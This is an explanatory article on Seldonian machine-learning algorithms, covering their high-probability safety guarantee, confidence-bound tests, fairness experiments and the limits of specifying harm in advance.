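# Seldonian algorithms as an AI safety method: what the approach of Stephen Giguere and co-authors guarantees, and where it stops

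## What a Seldonian algorithm guarantees

A Seldonian algorithm is a machine learning algorithm that lets its user define an undesirable behaviour and keeps the probability of returning a model that behaves that way at or below a level the user chooses. When the data give too little evidence that a model is acceptable, the algorithm returns no model and reports "No Solution Found" (NSF). Researchers have built Seldonian algorithms for regression (predicting a number), classification (sorting cases into categories) and reinforcement learning (learning a rule for choosing actions). The undesirable behaviour can be almost anything that can be measured from data, such as a grade predictor making errors that favour male students or an insulin controller letting blood sugar fall too low.

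*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published in *Science* in November 2019, brought the framework to a wide audience. The paper has six authors: Philip Thomas, Andrew Barto, Stephen Giguere and Yuriy Brun of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Bruno Castro da Silva of the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul, and Emma Brunskill of Stanford. The name "Seldonian" comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. Asimov's laws of robotics had failed in Seldon's world, and Thomas and colleagues think this was because the laws required certainty when only probabilities were available.

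The earliest version, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017), presented the same central constraint but had no classification experiments, and Giguere and Brun were not among its four authors. The contribution statement in *Science* credits Thomas with the idea, Thomas and Brunskill with the formal framework, and Giguere and Brun with the classification experiments. On the project's website, Thomas adds that Giguere created the classification algorithm's interface, which lets a user type in a definition of unfairness as a formula. Giguere's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Practical Machine Learning* (May 2021), supervised by Thomas and Brun, left the guarantee unchanged and addressed two obstacles to using it: how users can state complicated definitions of harm, and how the guarantee can still hold when a model encounters different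 data after release.

### From choosing a model to choosing an algorithm

In ordinary training, the designer picks a set Θ of possible models (all straight lines, say, or all neural networks of a certain shape) and an objective f, such as accuracy. The algorithm then searches Θ for the model θ with the highest estimated f(θ), since nobody can compute the true value from a finite sample. A user who wants to forbid something has to build the prohibition into Θ or f.

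The Seldonian problem moves the search up a level. The designer now looks for an algorithm a, not a model, and wants the most useful algorithm among those that satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The symbols need some care, because most misreadings of the guarantee start here.

- D is the whole training dataset, not a single example in it.
- a is the algorithm, a function that takes a dataset and gives back a model. So a(D) is the model that comes out when D goes in.
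- g is the constraint function, a number that measures how much undesirable behaviour a model produces. By convention a model is unsafe when g is above zero and safe otherwise.
- δ is the failure probability, which the user sets: the highest acceptable chance that the algorithm returns an unsafe model.

D is the only source of randomness in the formula. If the training procedure uses random numbers, the definition treats them as part of D. Once D is fixed, so are the model and its value of g, even if nobody knows that value. The probability therefore describes the process, not any one model. If someone collected a great many complete datasets from the same source and ran the algorithm on each, at most about 100δ per cent of the outputs would be unsafe. Thomas and colleagues compare this to "probably approximately correct" learning, an older branch of theory whose guarantees also hold with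 high probability over the draw of the training data.

The Seldonian approach constrains the algorithm, although the user cares about the model. The supplement to the *Science* paper considers two more direct formulations and rejects both. The first would require that a model θ be safe with probability at least 1 − δ. But a given model is either safe or unsafe, so that probability is always 0 or 1, and the requirement amounts to "choose a safe model", which doesn't help someone who doesn't know which models are safe. The second would let the algorithm choose freely among all models that the data support with confidence 1 − δ. With many models to choose from, some unsafe ones will look safe by luck, and the algorithm may well pick one of those. The chance of an unsafe choice can be as high as δ multiplied by the number of models, which is 100 per cent for twenty models at δ = 0.05.

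A user may also impose several constraints, each with its own g and δ, but the guarantee applies to each constraint separately. With two constraints at δ = 0.05, at least one could fail in up to 10 per cent of runs. A user who wants both to hold with 95 per cent probability has to set a smaller δ for each or combine them into a single g.

### Split, train, test

The definition doesn't specify how to build such an algorithm. *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial from the project at UMass Amherst, warns against speaking of "the" Seldonian algorithm. In practice, though, one simple design dominates.

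The algorithm first splits the dataset into two parts. Giguere's worked example splits it in half; the regression algorithms in the *Science* paper train on 20 per cent and keep 80 per cent for the test.

Next, candidate selection uses the training part to produce one model, the candidate. The guarantee holds for any training method, but a method that only maximizes accuracy will often produce candidates that fail the later test. The usual design therefore looks for the most accurate model that it predicts will pass. It predicts this by running the test on the training part, adjusted for the size of the test part. Such predictions tend to be too optimistic because the model has already been fitted to those examples, so the tutorial doubles the safety margin at this stage, a correction it calls "a hack". A wrong prediction can leave the user without a model, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee.

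The safety test then evaluates the candidate on data held out from training. It computes an upper confidence bound on g, a value that, over repeated draws of the test data, is at or above the true g at least 1 − δ of the time. If the bound is zero or below, the algorithm returns the candidate; otherwise, it returns NSF.

The guarantee depends on keeping the two parts separate. A confidence bound is valid for a model that was fixed before anyone looked at the test cases. If training uses those cases, the candidate becomes the model that happened to look best on them, which is the same problem as in the second rejected formulation above. Suppose twenty unsafe models each have a 5 per cent chance of passing a test, independently of one another. The chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent, so an algorithm that tried all twenty and returned whichever passed would fail with that probability,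 whatever δ the user had set. A user who gets NSF, adjusts the training settings and tries again on the same test data is doing the same thing by hand.

Giguere defines NSF as safe by setting g(NSF) to zero. This guarantees that a Seldonian algorithm always exists, since an algorithm that returns NSF for every dataset never returns an unsafe model. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the objective f to give such an algorithm a low score. The convention makes most sense when the algorithm is only proposing to improve on an acceptable existing option, such as a doctor's current dosing plan, because NSF then means keeping that option. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) apply the framework to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* and leave the decision after NSF to the practitioner, who may go back to the original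 model. Where there is no fallback and somebody must still decide, Thomas and colleagues accept that the formulation may not be viable.

An output of NSF also doesn't show why the algorithm failed to return a model. The user may have supplied too little data, training may have picked a poor candidate, or the user may have asked for something impossible, such as a model that meets two incompatible definitions of fairness.

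### Hoeffding's inequality and the t-test

How much evidence is needed to pass the safety test depends on how the test computes the upper bound. Giguere works through a regression problem in which a bad event either happens or doesn't in each case. For example, the model might miss the true value by more than a set amount. The user chooses a tolerance τ, the largest fraction of cases in which they accept the event. The constraint function is the model's true rate of bad events minus τ, so it is above zero exactly when the event happens more often than the user accepts.

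The true rate is unknown, but the test data give an observed rate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far the two are likely to lie apart. With n test cases, the upper bound on g is

observed rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) − τ.

Suppose the tolerance is τ = 0.10, the failure probability is δ = 0.05, and splitting a dataset of 2,000 in half leaves 1,000 test cases. The margin is then √(ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 1,000)), or about 0.039. For the bound to be zero or below, the observed rate must be at most 0.10 − 0.039, or about 0.061, so a candidate passes only if it causes the bad event on no more than 61 of the 1,000 test cases. A model with a true rate of 8 per cent is within the user's tolerance but will nearly always fail the test.

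Hoeffding's inequality requires only that the examples be independent draws from one unchanging distribution (statisticians write "i.i.d.") and that the measured quantity lie within a known range, here 0 to 1. The distribution can have any shape. However, the resulting bound is much more cautious than the user requested. A model whose true rate was just above 10 per cent would produce 61 or fewer bad events in 1,000 less than once in 100,000 tries, when the user had been willing to accept one in twenty.

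Student's t-test gives a tighter bound. Its margin is the standard deviation of the test results, divided by √n, times a constant that depends on δ (about 1.65 in this case). When bad events happen in fewer than one case in ten, the standard deviation is small, so the margin shrinks to about 0.015, and a candidate with 85 bad events in 1,000 now passes. However, the t-test assumes that the average of the test results follows a normal distribution, the bell curve. The central limit theorem makes this nearly true when there are many cases, but not exactly true. In this example, a model with a true rate just above 10 per cent would pass about 6 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the promised 5 per cent.

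Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian when its guarantee rests on a reasonable but false assumption of this kind. They don't allow a designer to call such an algorithm Seldonian by declaring that it applies only to normally distributed averages, if people will actually use it on problems where the averages aren't normal. But they also point out that high-risk medical research relies on the t-test all the time. The overshoot in the example above is small, and both tests depend far more on the data being i.i.d. than the results depend on which test is used.

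UMass Amherst's *Plotting*, another of the project's tutorials, tests a quasi-Seldonian regression algorithm in simulation. The artificial task had two constraints, each with δ = 0.1, which required the model's mean squared error to stay between 1.25 and 2.0. Over 1,000 trials at each dataset size, from 32 examples to 65,536, the algorithm broke a constraint in at most 0.5 per cent of trials, far below the permitted 10 per cent. The t-test alone does not explain this low rate. Candidate selection, with its doubled margin, favoured models well within the limits, so few unsafe candidates reached the safety test.

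### Tolerance, failure probability, and the model in hand

The tolerance τ is how much harm a model may do and still count as safe, while the failure probability δ limits how often the algorithm may return a model that exceeds τ. The literature doesn't always distinguish the two clearly. Giguere at one point calls δ "a tolerance", and Chittepu and colleagues use the word for both. An introduction on the project's website, UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, says that the probability of undesirable behaviour will not exceed the level the user selects. If that level is 5 per cent, a layperson could easily take this to mean that at most 5 per cent of people will be harmed.

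With τ = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, a model that handles 10,000 cases may cause the bad event in 1,000 of them without violating the guarantee. Lowering δ to 0.001 makes the test harder to pass (the observed rate would now have to be about 0.041 or less), but a model with a true rate of 10 per cent still counts as safe. A user who wants less harm has to lower τ.

Somebody with a newly trained model most wants to know how likely the model is to be unsafe, given that the algorithm returned it. This probability can exceed δ.

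A Seldonian algorithm can meet its guarantee even when every model it returns is unsafe. Suppose the training step produces only unsafe candidates, all with true harm rates a little over 10 per cent, and the safety test makes as many mistakes as δ = 0.05 permits. Over 1,000 separate datasets, the test rejects 950 candidates and passes 50. The guarantee holds because only those 50 outputs, 5 per cent of the total, are unsafe. The other 950 are NSF, which counts as safe.

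Statisticians know this error from ordinary significance testing. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) list it among common misinterpretations in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. People suppose that when they reject a hypothesis at the 5 per cent level, they have a 5 per cent chance of being mistaken. But if the hypothesis is true, Greenland and colleagues write, "the chance you are in error is 100 %, not 5 %". In the Seldonian case the hypothesis is that the candidate model is unsafe, and returning the model amounts to rejecting that hypothesis.

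Even in less extreme cases, many of the returned models can be unsafe. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 candidates are unsafe and 100 are safe, and the test passes 5 per cent of the unsafe ones and 60 per cent of the safe ones. The algorithm then returns 45 unsafe models and 60 safe ones. The failure rate over all 1,000 runs is 4.5 per cent, which is within the limit, but 43 per cent of the returned models are unsafe.

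The guarantee does imply a weaker bound: the chance that a returned model is unsafe is at most δ divided by the chance that the algorithm returns a model. In the tutorial's simulation, the algorithm found a solution in about 80 per cent of trials once it had plenty of data, so the bound for each constraint would be 0.1/0.8, or 12.5 per cent, which is close enough to δ to be useful. If an algorithm returns a model in only 5 per cent of runs, at δ = 0.05, the bound is 100 per cent and therefore uninformative. A user who runs the algorithm once, on the only dataset available, sees a model or NSF and does not learn how often other datasets would have produced a model. To calculate the probability that the returned model is unsafe, the user would also need to know how often the training step produces safe candidates, which the safety test does not measure.

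Recent work still words the guarantee in a way that invites the mistake. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), which contrasts Seldonian bounds with guarantees about average risk, says Seldonian algorithms guarantee that the deployed policy meets the constraints with probability at least 1 − δ. That is correct if "deployed" covers the runs that end in NSF and the user's fallback in those runs is itself safe. It is false if applied only to the runs in which the algorithm returns a new model.

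## Why it appealed, and the need to name the harm in advance

Much of the appeal of the Seldonian approach is that it shifts the job of dealing with a model's misbehavior from the user to the researcher who designs the algorithm. Thomas and colleagues had in mind users who know their own field well but aren't experts in machine learning or statistics. With ordinary methods, these users have to find out why a model misbehaves and then fix it. A Seldonian algorithm requires them only to define the harm and set δ.

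An example in the supplement to the *Science* paper shows how hard the user's job can otherwise be. Job applicants come from two equally large groups, A and B, whose true aptitudes average 1 and −1 on a scale that runs roughly from −3 to 3. Each applicant's résumé score is their aptitude plus random noise. A company fits a straight line to predict aptitude from the score alone, without using the applicant's group. Given unlimited data, the best line predicts an aptitude of two-thirds of the score. Its predictions average 0.67 for group A, which is 0.33 too low, and −0.67 for group B, which is 0.33 too high, so it underrates A relative to B by 0.67.

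The groups are the same size, the records are accurate, and more data wouldn't close the gap between the two groups' average errors. The gap arises because a line that minimizes squared error on noisy scores pulls every prediction towards the overall average, which hurts the group whose own average is higher. Few hiring managers would work that out, but with a Seldonian algorithm they don't have to. They ask for the gap to stay below, say, 0.1, and the algorithm looks for a line that meets that limit.

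Sometimes the user doesn't need a formula. UMass Amherst describes a medical researcher who marks the records in which a patient's blood sugar is dangerously low. The researcher has to recognize the harm, but doesn't need to know which insulin settings would cause it.

### Hard constraints and penalties

Giguere compares the approach with older ways of keeping a model within limits. A hard constraint excludes unsafe models before training begins. This works well when the user knows which models are unsafe, but nobody can tell whether a neural network will treat women unfairly by looking at its thousands of weights.

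A penalty, or soft constraint, leaves every model available and makes the harmful ones less attractive. The algorithm maximizes

accuracy(θ) − λ g(θ),

where λ sets how much accuracy the user would give up to reduce the harm g. The trouble is choosing λ. In the résumé example, Thomas and colleagues found that λ had to be about 4.9 to hold the average gap to 0.1, and they found this by running experiments with far more data than a real user would have. The 0.1 is much easier to choose, because it is in the same units as aptitude. Even a well-chosen λ can fail on a small dataset, where an unfair model may look fair by luck and so incur almost no penalty.

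Chance-constrained programming is closest in form to the Seldonian approach, since it also limits the probability of breaking a constraint. Giguere points out that its standard versions assume the user knows the probability distribution behind the data. A Seldonian algorithm uses held-out data instead.

An algorithm can use both a penalty and a safety test, as one of the regression algorithms in *Science* does. A badly chosen λ may then reduce accuracy or lead to No Solution Found, but the safety test still applies. Giguere also concedes that Seldonian algorithms are harder to design, and that an algorithm built for one particular definition of harm may be better when returning no solution is unacceptable.

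### Predicting student grades

The best-known demonstration used records of 43,303 students in Brazil. The task was to predict each student's grade point average over the first three semesters of university, on a scale from 0 to 4, from nine entrance exam scores. Thomas and colleagues defined unfairness as a difference of more than 0.05 between the average prediction errors for men and for women, and set δ at 0.05.

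Three standard methods (linear regression, a small neural network and a random forest) predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, with a gap of 0.27 or 0.28 grade points. Two versions of the quasi-Seldonian algorithm had gaps of 0.03 and a third had a gap of 0.01, though the predictions from these versions were slightly less accurate overall.

Linear regression with a penalty had a gap of 0.26 at λ = 0.1 but only 0.04 at λ = 1, inside the limit of 0.05. Thomas and colleagues reply that the error bars at λ = 1 still imply too high a chance of exceeding the limit, and that a user wouldn't have known to pick 1. The first point is weaker because they trained each model on all the students but one, repeating this for every student, so the training sets were nearly identical. This is a good way to measure the gap on these data, but not how often an algorithm would fail on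 fresh datasets, which is what δ limits.

A second experiment tested the failure rate more directly. The task was to predict whether a student's average would be 3.0 or higher, under five definitions of fairness from the research literature. Thomas and colleagues ran 250 trials for each definition and each dataset size. In each trial, they drew a new training set and checked the resulting model on a larger set of other students.

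| Definition | What the limit applied to | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Ratio of the lower to the higher rate of "3.0 or above" predictions, comparing men and women | At least 0.80 |
| Demographic parity | Difference between those two rates | At most 0.15 |
| Equal opportunity | Difference in false-negative rates (good students predicted to fall short) | At most 0.20 |
| Predictive equality | Difference in false-positive rates (weaker students predicted to do well) | At most 0.20 |
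| Equalized odds | Both kinds of error together | At most 0.35 |

The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms stayed below the permitted 5 per cent failure rate for all five definitions of fairness. The standard methods usually returned unfair models however much data they had.

The comparison also included two methods designed for fairness, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, and each violated at least one fairness definition. Some of those failures mean little because they involved definitions the methods weren't built for. The Fairlearn code covered only demographic parity and equalized odds, so the experimenters had it enforce equalized odds in place of the other three definitions. Fairness Constraints was built only for disparate impact. The failures on small datasets matter more, because both methods often returned unfair models there even under the definitions they were built for.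 The Seldonian algorithms often returned no model at all on small datasets, but with enough data they returned models about as accurate as the best of the alternatives.

### Typing in a definition

A user who can choose among five definitions, or write a sixth, needs a way to tell the algorithm which one to enforce. Early Seldonian algorithms mostly assumed that g was a single average minus a tolerance. That form can express "the rate of bad events must be below 10 per cent" but not the 80 per cent rule for disparate impact, which uses a ratio of two averages.

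Giguere's interface lets g be any formula that combines several averages using arithmetic, absolute values, maxima and minima. The user types the formula as text. A parser, a program that works out the formula's structure, turns it into a tree with the averages and fixed numbers at the tips and the operations at the branching points. The algorithm computes a confidence interval for each average from the data, then combines the intervals at each branching point until it has one for the whole formula.

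Suppose the user types

|FN[male] − FN[female]| ≤ 0.1,

where FN is the false-negative rate, and sets δ = 0.05. The formula contains two averages, so each interval may fail with probability 0.025. Say the data put the men's rate between 0.20 and 0.26 and the women's between 0.17 and 0.23. The difference then lies between 0.20 − 0.23 = −0.03 and 0.26 − 0.17 = 0.09, and its absolute value lies between 0 and 0.09. Subtracting the tolerance of 0.1 gives an upper bound on g of −0.01, and the model passes.

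Giguere tested the bounds on records of 5,278 people convicted of crimes. The news organization ProPublica had published the records for its investigation of COMPAS, a system that scores the risk of reoffending. He trained one model, computed its true g on the whole population, and then drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 records each. For all five fairness definitions, the upper bound was above the true g in at least 95 per cent of samples.

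The bounds can be much looser than necessary because the method combines intervals as if each average could take any value in its range regardless of the others. If a formula adds two quantities that always cancel, their sum is zero, but the computed interval is still wide. As a result, the algorithm rejects more good models than it needs to.

### Press, Congress and a toolkit

*Wired*, the *Los Angeles Times* and *The Economist* covered the *Science* paper, as did outlets in Spain, Russia and China, according to UMass Amherst's *AI Safety Research*, the project's news page. By January 2020 the paper was in the top 0.1 per cent of publications tracked by Altmetric, which counts mentions of research in the media and online. In February 2020 Thomas testified to the artificial intelligence task force of the US House Committee on Financial Services, at a hearing on bias in financial algorithms.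 Google and Facebook gave Thomas and Brun research awards in 2021.

This list comes from the researchers themselves. It is good evidence that the work drew attention, but only weak evidence that anyone outside the group used the algorithms. Most of the academic follow-up it records is the group's own, including a 2019 paper that applied the method to loan approval, predictions of reoffending and an online tutorial. The language-model work by Chittepu and colleagues and *Conformal Policy Control* came later.

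In 2023 the group released software meant for ordinary engineers. *Seldonian Toolkit*, by Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, describes a library that trains and tests models, a second library that compares them with standard methods, and a browser interface where users build constraints by dragging blocks. The software works with common tools such as PyTorch and scikit-learn. Austin Hoag, the first author, worked at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that supports research on threats to humanity's survival and that helped fund the project with a gift. This links the work directly to people worried about extreme risks from AI. However, the toolkit's examples are about loans, house prices and insulin pumps, and the users mentioned in the paper are six groups of graduate students at the University of Massachusetts.

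### What the formula leaves out

All of this assumes that g measures what the user cares about. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the framework doesn't give machines morality or human-like values, and doesn't prevent harms the user never considered. For the second problem, they cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues.

The grade experiment shows how much a sensible constraint can miss. The constraint compared men with women, so a model could pass while underrating poor students or students from a particular region. It also compared average errors. If a model predicted grades half a point too high for half of the women and half a point too low for the other half, their average error would be zero.

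A formula can also differ from what its writer meant. Giguere describes equal opportunity as a comparison of false-negative rates. But the formula in his experiment compares how often the model wrongly predicts reoffending for white and non-white people, which is the false-positive rate if "positive" means a prediction of reoffending. The formula for predictive equality has the opposite mix-up. These mix-ups don't affect his test of the bounds, which were valid for the formulas as written. But a user making a real decision would get a guarantee about the wrong kind of error, and no safety test could detect the mistake.

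Even the right formula involves a choice between competing ideas of fairness. Suppose one person wants two groups to have equal average predictions, and another wants them to have equal average errors. The gap in errors is the gap in predictions minus the real gap between the groups. In the résumé example the real gap is 2 points, so equal predictions produce an error gap of 2 points, and no model can satisfy both people. Returning No Solution Found is better than ignoring one of the two requests without saying so, but somebody still has to decide which matters more.

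Averages also hide severity. A model that causes a minor harm, scored 1, in one case out of 100 has the same average harm as a model that causes a disaster, scored 1,000, in one case out of 100,000. If g only counts whether something bad happened, the second model looks a thousand times safer. Users can account for severity if they think of it. The measure of low blood sugar in the diabetes experiment gives extra weight to severe episodes, and Giguere suggests adding special bounds for conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes. His interface can't handle formulas that put one average inside another, as the usual definition of variance does.

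Some harms are hard to express as a formula. Hoag and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing robot that broke a child's finger. They say that users should be able to forbid this, but that a non-expert would struggle to write the mathematics. Labelling past records, as in the diabetes example, avoids the need for a formula, but only works for harms that have already appeared in the records or in a simulation. Chittepu and colleagues score harm with a model trained on human judgements, so the guarantee depends on that model's scores.

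### Harms that come later

A decision can look fair when it is made and cause harm later. A social media company might train a model to predict which posts will keep people engaged, and find months later that its users have become more hostile to one another. Accuracy and error rates don't measure this harm, because it comes from how people respond to the predictions.

*Beyond Prediction* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution called THEIA, a Seldonian classification algorithm that places limits on such later effects. Earlier methods needed a mathematical model of how predictions lead to consequences, but THEIA needs only records from a previous model: the input data for each person, the prediction, and a number for what happened to that person afterwards.

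Those records show only what happened under the old model. THEIA uses them to estimate what would happen under a new one by reweighting the outcomes, a technique known as importance sampling. It multiplies each recorded outcome by the probability that the new model would make the same prediction, divided by the probability that the old model would. Suppose the old model had a 20 per cent chance of predicting that a certain user would engage with political posts, and the new one has a 60 per cent chance. If the old model did make that prediction, the user's outcome counts three times. The average of the weighted outcomes estimates the new model's effect, and THEIA then computes the usual upper bound and runs the safety test.

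In one experiment, a classifier predicted whether young people in US foster care were likely to get a job. The predictions could affect decisions about financial aid, and the constraints required different demographic groups to benefit about equally from the classifier's use. Weber and colleagues report that THEIA found accurate models that met the constraints.

The method requires records from an old model that chose its predictions partly at random, with known probabilities, and had some chance of making any prediction the new model might make. Someone must also have measured the later effect of those predictions, or a reasonable proxy for it. In the social media example, Weber and colleagues use sentiment scores as a loose proxy for polarization. THEIA also treats each person's outcome as independent of everyone else's, but hostility can spread from one user to the next. It therefore extends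 the guarantee only to delayed harms that somebody foresaw and recorded, though such harms are often unforeseen.

### Open-ended goals

A grade predictor can only output a number, which limits the ways it can do harm, and a careful user could think of most of them. A robot or software agent with a broad goal can act in far more ways, many of which will never occur to its user.

In the supplement to the *Science* paper, Thomas and colleagues discuss such a case, in which a user wants a robot to obey Asimov's first law and never harm a human. They correctly argue that the user can't know which neural networks would lead the robot to hurt someone. Their framework doesn't require the user to know this, but it still needs a g that measures harm to humans. Broken fingers would count, and so presumably would fraud, invasions of privacy and bad medical advice. The user would need a way to measure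 each one in data.

A longer list of harms offers only limited protection, because training favours models that cause any unlisted harm that raises the objective f. A platform that limits polarization but otherwise maximizes engagement may end up with a model that keeps teenagers awake at night. A catch-all constraint such as "do nothing I would object to" covers unlisted harms in principle, but enforcing it requires predicting what the user would object to, which is the problem of human values that Thomas and colleagues set aside.

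These arguments about specification apply to Seldonian algorithms and to any other method whose guarantee covers only what somebody wrote down, including formal proofs of safety.

Thomas and colleagues can fairly answer that they had a narrower aim, which was to help people who know what they want to prevent but have had no effective way to tell the algorithm. The project's website, which gives Thomas's views and not necessarily those of his co-authors, describes the aim as making algorithms "obedient". Such obedience is very useful in an insulin pump, because doctors know what low blood sugar does and can measure it, but much less useful in a machine with a general goal, whose owner can't say in advance what to forbid.

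## Data, caution and changed conditions

Even a user who has named the right harm may not have enough data to rule it out. Giguere lists the drawbacks of Seldonian algorithms in his dissertation, several of which involve data. The safety test uses records that could otherwise have gone into training, and testing several candidates requires even more data. An answer of No Solution Found (NSF) is also unacceptable in some applications.

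Testing several candidates takes less extra data than the list suggests. A designer who wants to test twenty and keep an overall failure probability of 0.05 can run each test at 0.05/20, or 0.0025. With Hoeffding's inequality, the same margin then takes only twice as many test cases, because ln(1/0.0025) is twice ln(1/0.05). Rare harms increase the number of test cases needed by far more.

### How much data a rare harm needs

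Even if a candidate causes no harm in the test data, Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), and the candidate passes only if that margin is no larger than the tolerance τ. The test therefore needs at least ln(1/δ) / 2τ² cases. Because τ is squared, a tolerance ten times smaller requires a hundred times as much data.

Much of this is unnecessary. When a harm either happens or doesn't, the number of harms in n independent cases follows the binomial distribution, and a test can use that distribution directly. A model with a true harm rate of τ causes no harm in n cases with probability (1 − τ)ⁿ. Once n is large enough that this probability is at most δ, the test can safely pass a model that caused no harm in those cases.

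| Tolerance τ | Clean test cases needed, Hoeffding | Clean test cases needed, exact binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 150 | 29 |
| 0.01 | about 15,000 | 299 |
| 0.001 | about 1.5 million | 2,995 |

(All rows use δ = 0.05.)

At τ = 0.001 the exact test needs one five-hundredth as much data as the Hoeffding test, so a user who gets NSF from a Hoeffding test may only need a better test. But without further assumptions, no test can work with less data than the right-hand column lists. With fewer than 2,995 cases, a model just over the limit would produce a clean record more than 5 per cent of the time, and any test that passes clean records would pass it. If the user can accept only one harm in a million cases, the minimum is about three million clean cases.

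A good model will often need more test cases than the minimum. One with a harm rate of 0.0005, half the limit in the last row, would have only a 22 per cent chance of causing no harm in 2,995 cases. To have a four in five chance of passing, it would need a test with about 19,400 cases, which could allow up to 12 harms.

When harm is rare, the t-test can pass a candidate on too little data. If the test data contain no harm, their standard deviation is zero, so the margin is zero and the candidate passes however few cases there are. With τ = 0.01 and 100 test cases, a model just over the limit has a 37 per cent chance of a clean record, so the test passes it about seven times as often as δ = 0.05 permits. Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, warn that guarantees from the t-test may fail on very small datasets, and they recommend other confidence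 intervals there. But what counts as very small depends on how rare the harm is. With τ = 0.001, the same failure occurs at 1,000 cases.

### When returning nothing is acceptable

Giguere connects NSF with "safe fail", an older principle of safety engineering which holds that a system that is likely to fail should detect this and switch to a safe default. A self-driving car, for example, might hand control back to its driver. He says that NSF satisfies this principle during training. NSF does nothing after release, when the model runs without the algorithm.

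NSF is harmless when an acceptable system, such as a doctor's current dosing plan, stays in place, but it is useless to a university that has more applicants than places and no other way of choosing. It can also prolong harm if, for example, a bank wants a model because its loan officers discriminate. After NSF, those officers keep making the decisions, and this counts as safe under the convention that g(NSF) = 0.

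Users in the last two positions have a strong reason to run the algorithm again, but rerunning it weakens the guarantee. Each run can return an unsafe model with probability up to δ, so someone who repeats it until a model appears has up to a kδ chance of getting an unsafe one over k runs. At δ = 0.05, five runs allow a chance of up to 25 per cent, or about 23 per cent if each run uses fresh, independent data.

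The remedy is to divide δ among the runs. If δ is 0.05, a user who plans five runs can assign 0.01 to each. A user who doesn't know how many runs they will need can assign half of δ to the first, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on, and the total will never exceed δ.

When test data is reused, the kδ limit holds only if the user learns nothing from a failed test except that it failed. A user who checks which test cases caused the failure and adjusts the training to suit them is fitting the model to the test data, and the failure rate may then exceed kδ.

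### When the mix of people changes

The safety test also assumes i.i.d. data, meaning independent examples from one unchanging distribution. Independence can fail unnoticed, for example when 1,000 records come from 100 patients and each patient's ten records always agree. The test then has only 100 independent cases, so the correct Hoeffding margin is 0.12 rather than 0.04. Corrupted training data can also void the guarantee, because the test then measures harm on records that don't describe real cases.

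The "unchanging" part is harder to check because it concerns people the model hasn't met yet. Suppose a model harms 2 per cent of group A and 12 per cent of group B, and the user's limit is 5 per cent overall. In the training data, 80 per cent of people belong to group A and 20 per cent to group B, so the overall rate is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%,

and the model is safe. After release the groups become equal in size, and the rate rises to 7 per cent. The model still treats each group exactly as before, but it breaks the limit as soon as group B makes up more than 30 per cent of the people it meets. More data from the old mix wouldn't have helped, as it would only have made the test surer of the 4 per cent.

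Giguere calls this demographic shift, meaning that the groups change in size but nothing changes within them. If the user knows the new shares, the algorithm can correct for them by reweighting the test data, as THEIA does. Each group's weight is its new share divided by its old share, which gives 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for group A and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for group B. A test set of 1,000 people would typically contain 16 harms in group A and 24 in group B. The reweighted rate is (16 × 0.625 + 24 × 2.5) / 1,000, or 7 per cent, and the algorithm rejects the model without any data from the new population.

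The correction makes the test less precise. A single result can now count for as much as 2.5, so the Hoeffding margin is 2.5 times as wide, and returning it to its original width takes 6.25 times as many cases.

Users rarely know the new share of each group exactly, so Giguere's algorithms also accept a range, such as "group B will be between 20 and 50 per cent". A numerical search then looks for the mix within those ranges that gives the highest upper bound on harm, and the model passes only if that bound is acceptable. The method treats certain facts about the old mix as known, but in practice it estimates them from the training data, which Giguere lists as a limitation.

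### What the experiments found

Giguere tested these algorithms on the Brazilian student records, again with constraints that compared men with women. This time, the racial mix of the students could change after training. For each model, he searched the permitted mixes for the one that made it least fair. Ordinary Seldonian algorithms satisfied the constraints on the original mix but violated them in more than 5 per cent of trials on the worst one. The new algorithms consistently satisfied the constraints on both.

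However, the version based on Hoeffding's inequality managed this by never returning a model. Only the t-test version, which is quasi-Seldonian, produced anything usable. The Hoeffding version probably returned nothing because its margin grows in proportion to the most that one student can count. In the student data, the smallest racial group made up 0.2 per cent of students, and the permitted range let it grow to about 30 per cent, so one student could count roughly 150 times.

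Each failure rate also comes from only 25 trials. By the arithmetic used in the table above, zero failures in 25 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 11 per cent, so no single result could confirm a limit of 5 per cent. The results were the same across five definitions of fairness, which makes them more convincing together than any one is alone.

The new algorithms were more robust but less accurate, and they needed more data. Requiring fairness under every permitted mix generally lowered the accuracy of the best linear model Giguere could find by about five percentage points, and the algorithms' own models were much less accurate than that model. He suspects that the best models were too close to the limit to pass the test. Under the definition called predictive equality, the most accurate model that was fair on the original mix had a g of −0.0126, so the upper bound could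 exceed g by up to 0.0126 and the model would still pass. For the most accurate model that stayed fair under the shift, g was −0.0021. Since the margin between g and its bound shrinks with the square root of the sample size, fitting it into a gap six times smaller takes about 36 times as much data, other things being equal.

The 2022 paper named the method Shifty and gave a more favourable account of its drawbacks. Giguere and colleagues also tested it on records of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. The models predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, the fairness constraints compared Black and white people, and the proportions of men and women changed. When the shifts were known, Shifty stayed within the 5 per cent failure limit on both datasets. Methods without such guarantees, including Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, often exceeded the limit, though Fairlearn was consistently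 fair under one definition on the census data. Shifty was about as accurate on the census data as the best competing method.

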